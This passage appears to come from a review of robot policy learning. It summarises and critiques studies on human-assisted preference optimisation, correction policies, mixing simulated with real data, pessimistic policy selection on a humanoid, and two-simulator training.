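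In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) get human feedback from the robot's own attempts. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The method marks the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable, and treats the person's corrections and the robot's other actions as desirable. It doesn't need pairs of actions to compare, which are hard to collect on a real robot because nobody can return it to exactly the same state to try something else. But the mistake may have happened more than ten actions before the takeover, and some of the ten may have been fine.

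In simulation, this raised the average success rate on four tasks from 40.5% to 48%. DPO lowered it to 37% when the rejected actions were random variations of the policy's own actions. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of real mistakes in the training data.

They also tested the method on a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. After 20 attempts with human help, success rose from 13 to 17 out of 20 trials. They then changed the stick's position, the tablecloth or the stick's colour, and ran 20 trials for each change. Across the original setup and the three changes, the trained policy succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, compared with 25 for the original policy and 22 for one that only imitated the collected data. Marking the failures seems to have helped. The original policy had learned from real demonstrations, so the study doesn't show whether the same method would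 improve a policy trained on simulator labels.

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with policies trained in simulation. A person corrected a real robot arm as it assembled furniture, in 17 to 100 attempts per task. The researchers left the original policy unchanged and trained a second one to predict the corrections and when to apply them. They then tested the combined policy on the real arm, deliberately making conditions differ from the simulator in five ways, such as using different objects or a weaker controller. It succeeded in 77% of these trials on average. The best alternative method, which trained the original policy further on the corrections, succeeded in 18%. The researchers found that further training tended to erase what the policy had learned in simulation.

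Developers can also mix real recordings with simulated ones from the start. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Maddukuri and colleagues in which adding simulated data to real data improved real-world performance by 38% on average. In another study the survey covers, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too.

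### Choosing which policy to deploy

Training produces many slightly different policies. Their rewards rise at first, then fluctuate around a steady level, and someone has to choose one of them for the robot. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, propose a pessimistic way to choose:

1. Run each policy in a simulator and record how often each level of reward occurs.
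2. Shift these frequencies towards low rewards as far as a limit k allows.
3. Calculate the average reward with the shifted frequencies.
4. Rank the policies by this worst-case average.

For small values of k, the worst-case average is the ordinary average minus √k times the standard deviation. Suppose one policy averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and another averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With k = 0.25, their worst-case averages are 0.70 and about 0.76, so the steadier policy ranks higher.

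Khor and Weng tested this on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. For 13 policies stepping in place, training reward had a negative rank correlation with real performance, a simulated version of the test had a correlation below 0.25, and the worst-case average reached 0.55 with the best k. They also tested five policies on foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. When they scored only stability, the correlation rose from −0.3 to as much as 0.9. With a broader score, the simulator had already ranked the five policies perfectly.

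Khor and Weng give no reliable way to choose k in advance, and they could identify the best values only after the hardware tests. With five policies, a random ranking has a 4% chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.9, and trying several values of k raises the chance of getting such a result by luck.

They also present a proof that the worst-case ranking is always at least as reliable as the ordinary one, but the proof wrongly assumes that shifting the frequencies towards low rewards always makes rewards less variable. If a policy earns 1 point in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, shifting to equal frequencies raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.25.

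Pessimistic ranking can only give more weight to failures that occur in the simulator. In the can example, the fast drop has a higher simulated success rate and a lower standard deviation than careful placement, so the method would still rank it first. But the method takes little extra compute because it reuses simulated runs, and it could help researchers decide which policies to try on hardware first.

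### When matching reality gets in the way

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) that efforts to make simulation match reality can hold training back.

One of their objections is that realism can stop a policy from learning. Early in training, a policy tries random movements, and a light robot soon makes something like a step by chance. A heavy robot needs much stiffer joint control to hold itself up. Doubling a robot's size in every dimension raises the required stiffness 16-fold but the motors' maximum torque only 8-fold. Random movements then quickly hit the torque limit, and the policy learns little from them. Softer control makes learning easier but doesn't match the real robot. The policies that couldn't learn to grasp with low friction had a similar problem.

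The other objection to a realistic simulator is that a project can become dependent on it. Engineers spend a long time measuring friction, delays and motor behaviour, and the settings that work in one simulator may not work in another. Eventually switching takes too much work, even if a different simulator would be better for training.

Morgenstein and colleagues propose using two simulators. They first trained the Apollo robot to walk in IsaacLab, using a simplified body with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. At the same time, they trained a network to predict the robot's next pose. A second policy then learned to follow these predicted poses in a detailed MuJoCo model that engineers had checked against the real robot. The researchers ran this second policy on the real robot.

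The Apollo example includes no figures for how well Apollo walked and no comparison with a policy trained only in the detailed model, so it shows that the procedure can work but not that it is better. The procedure makes the training stage more flexible, but it still needs one simulator that accurately matches reality.

The difficulty of switching between simulators also matters for simulator labels. A team with the resources to maintain only one realistic simulator will probably use it both to label preference pairs and to test the resulting policy. It will then have no held-out simulator for checking whether the policy has learned to exploit the first.
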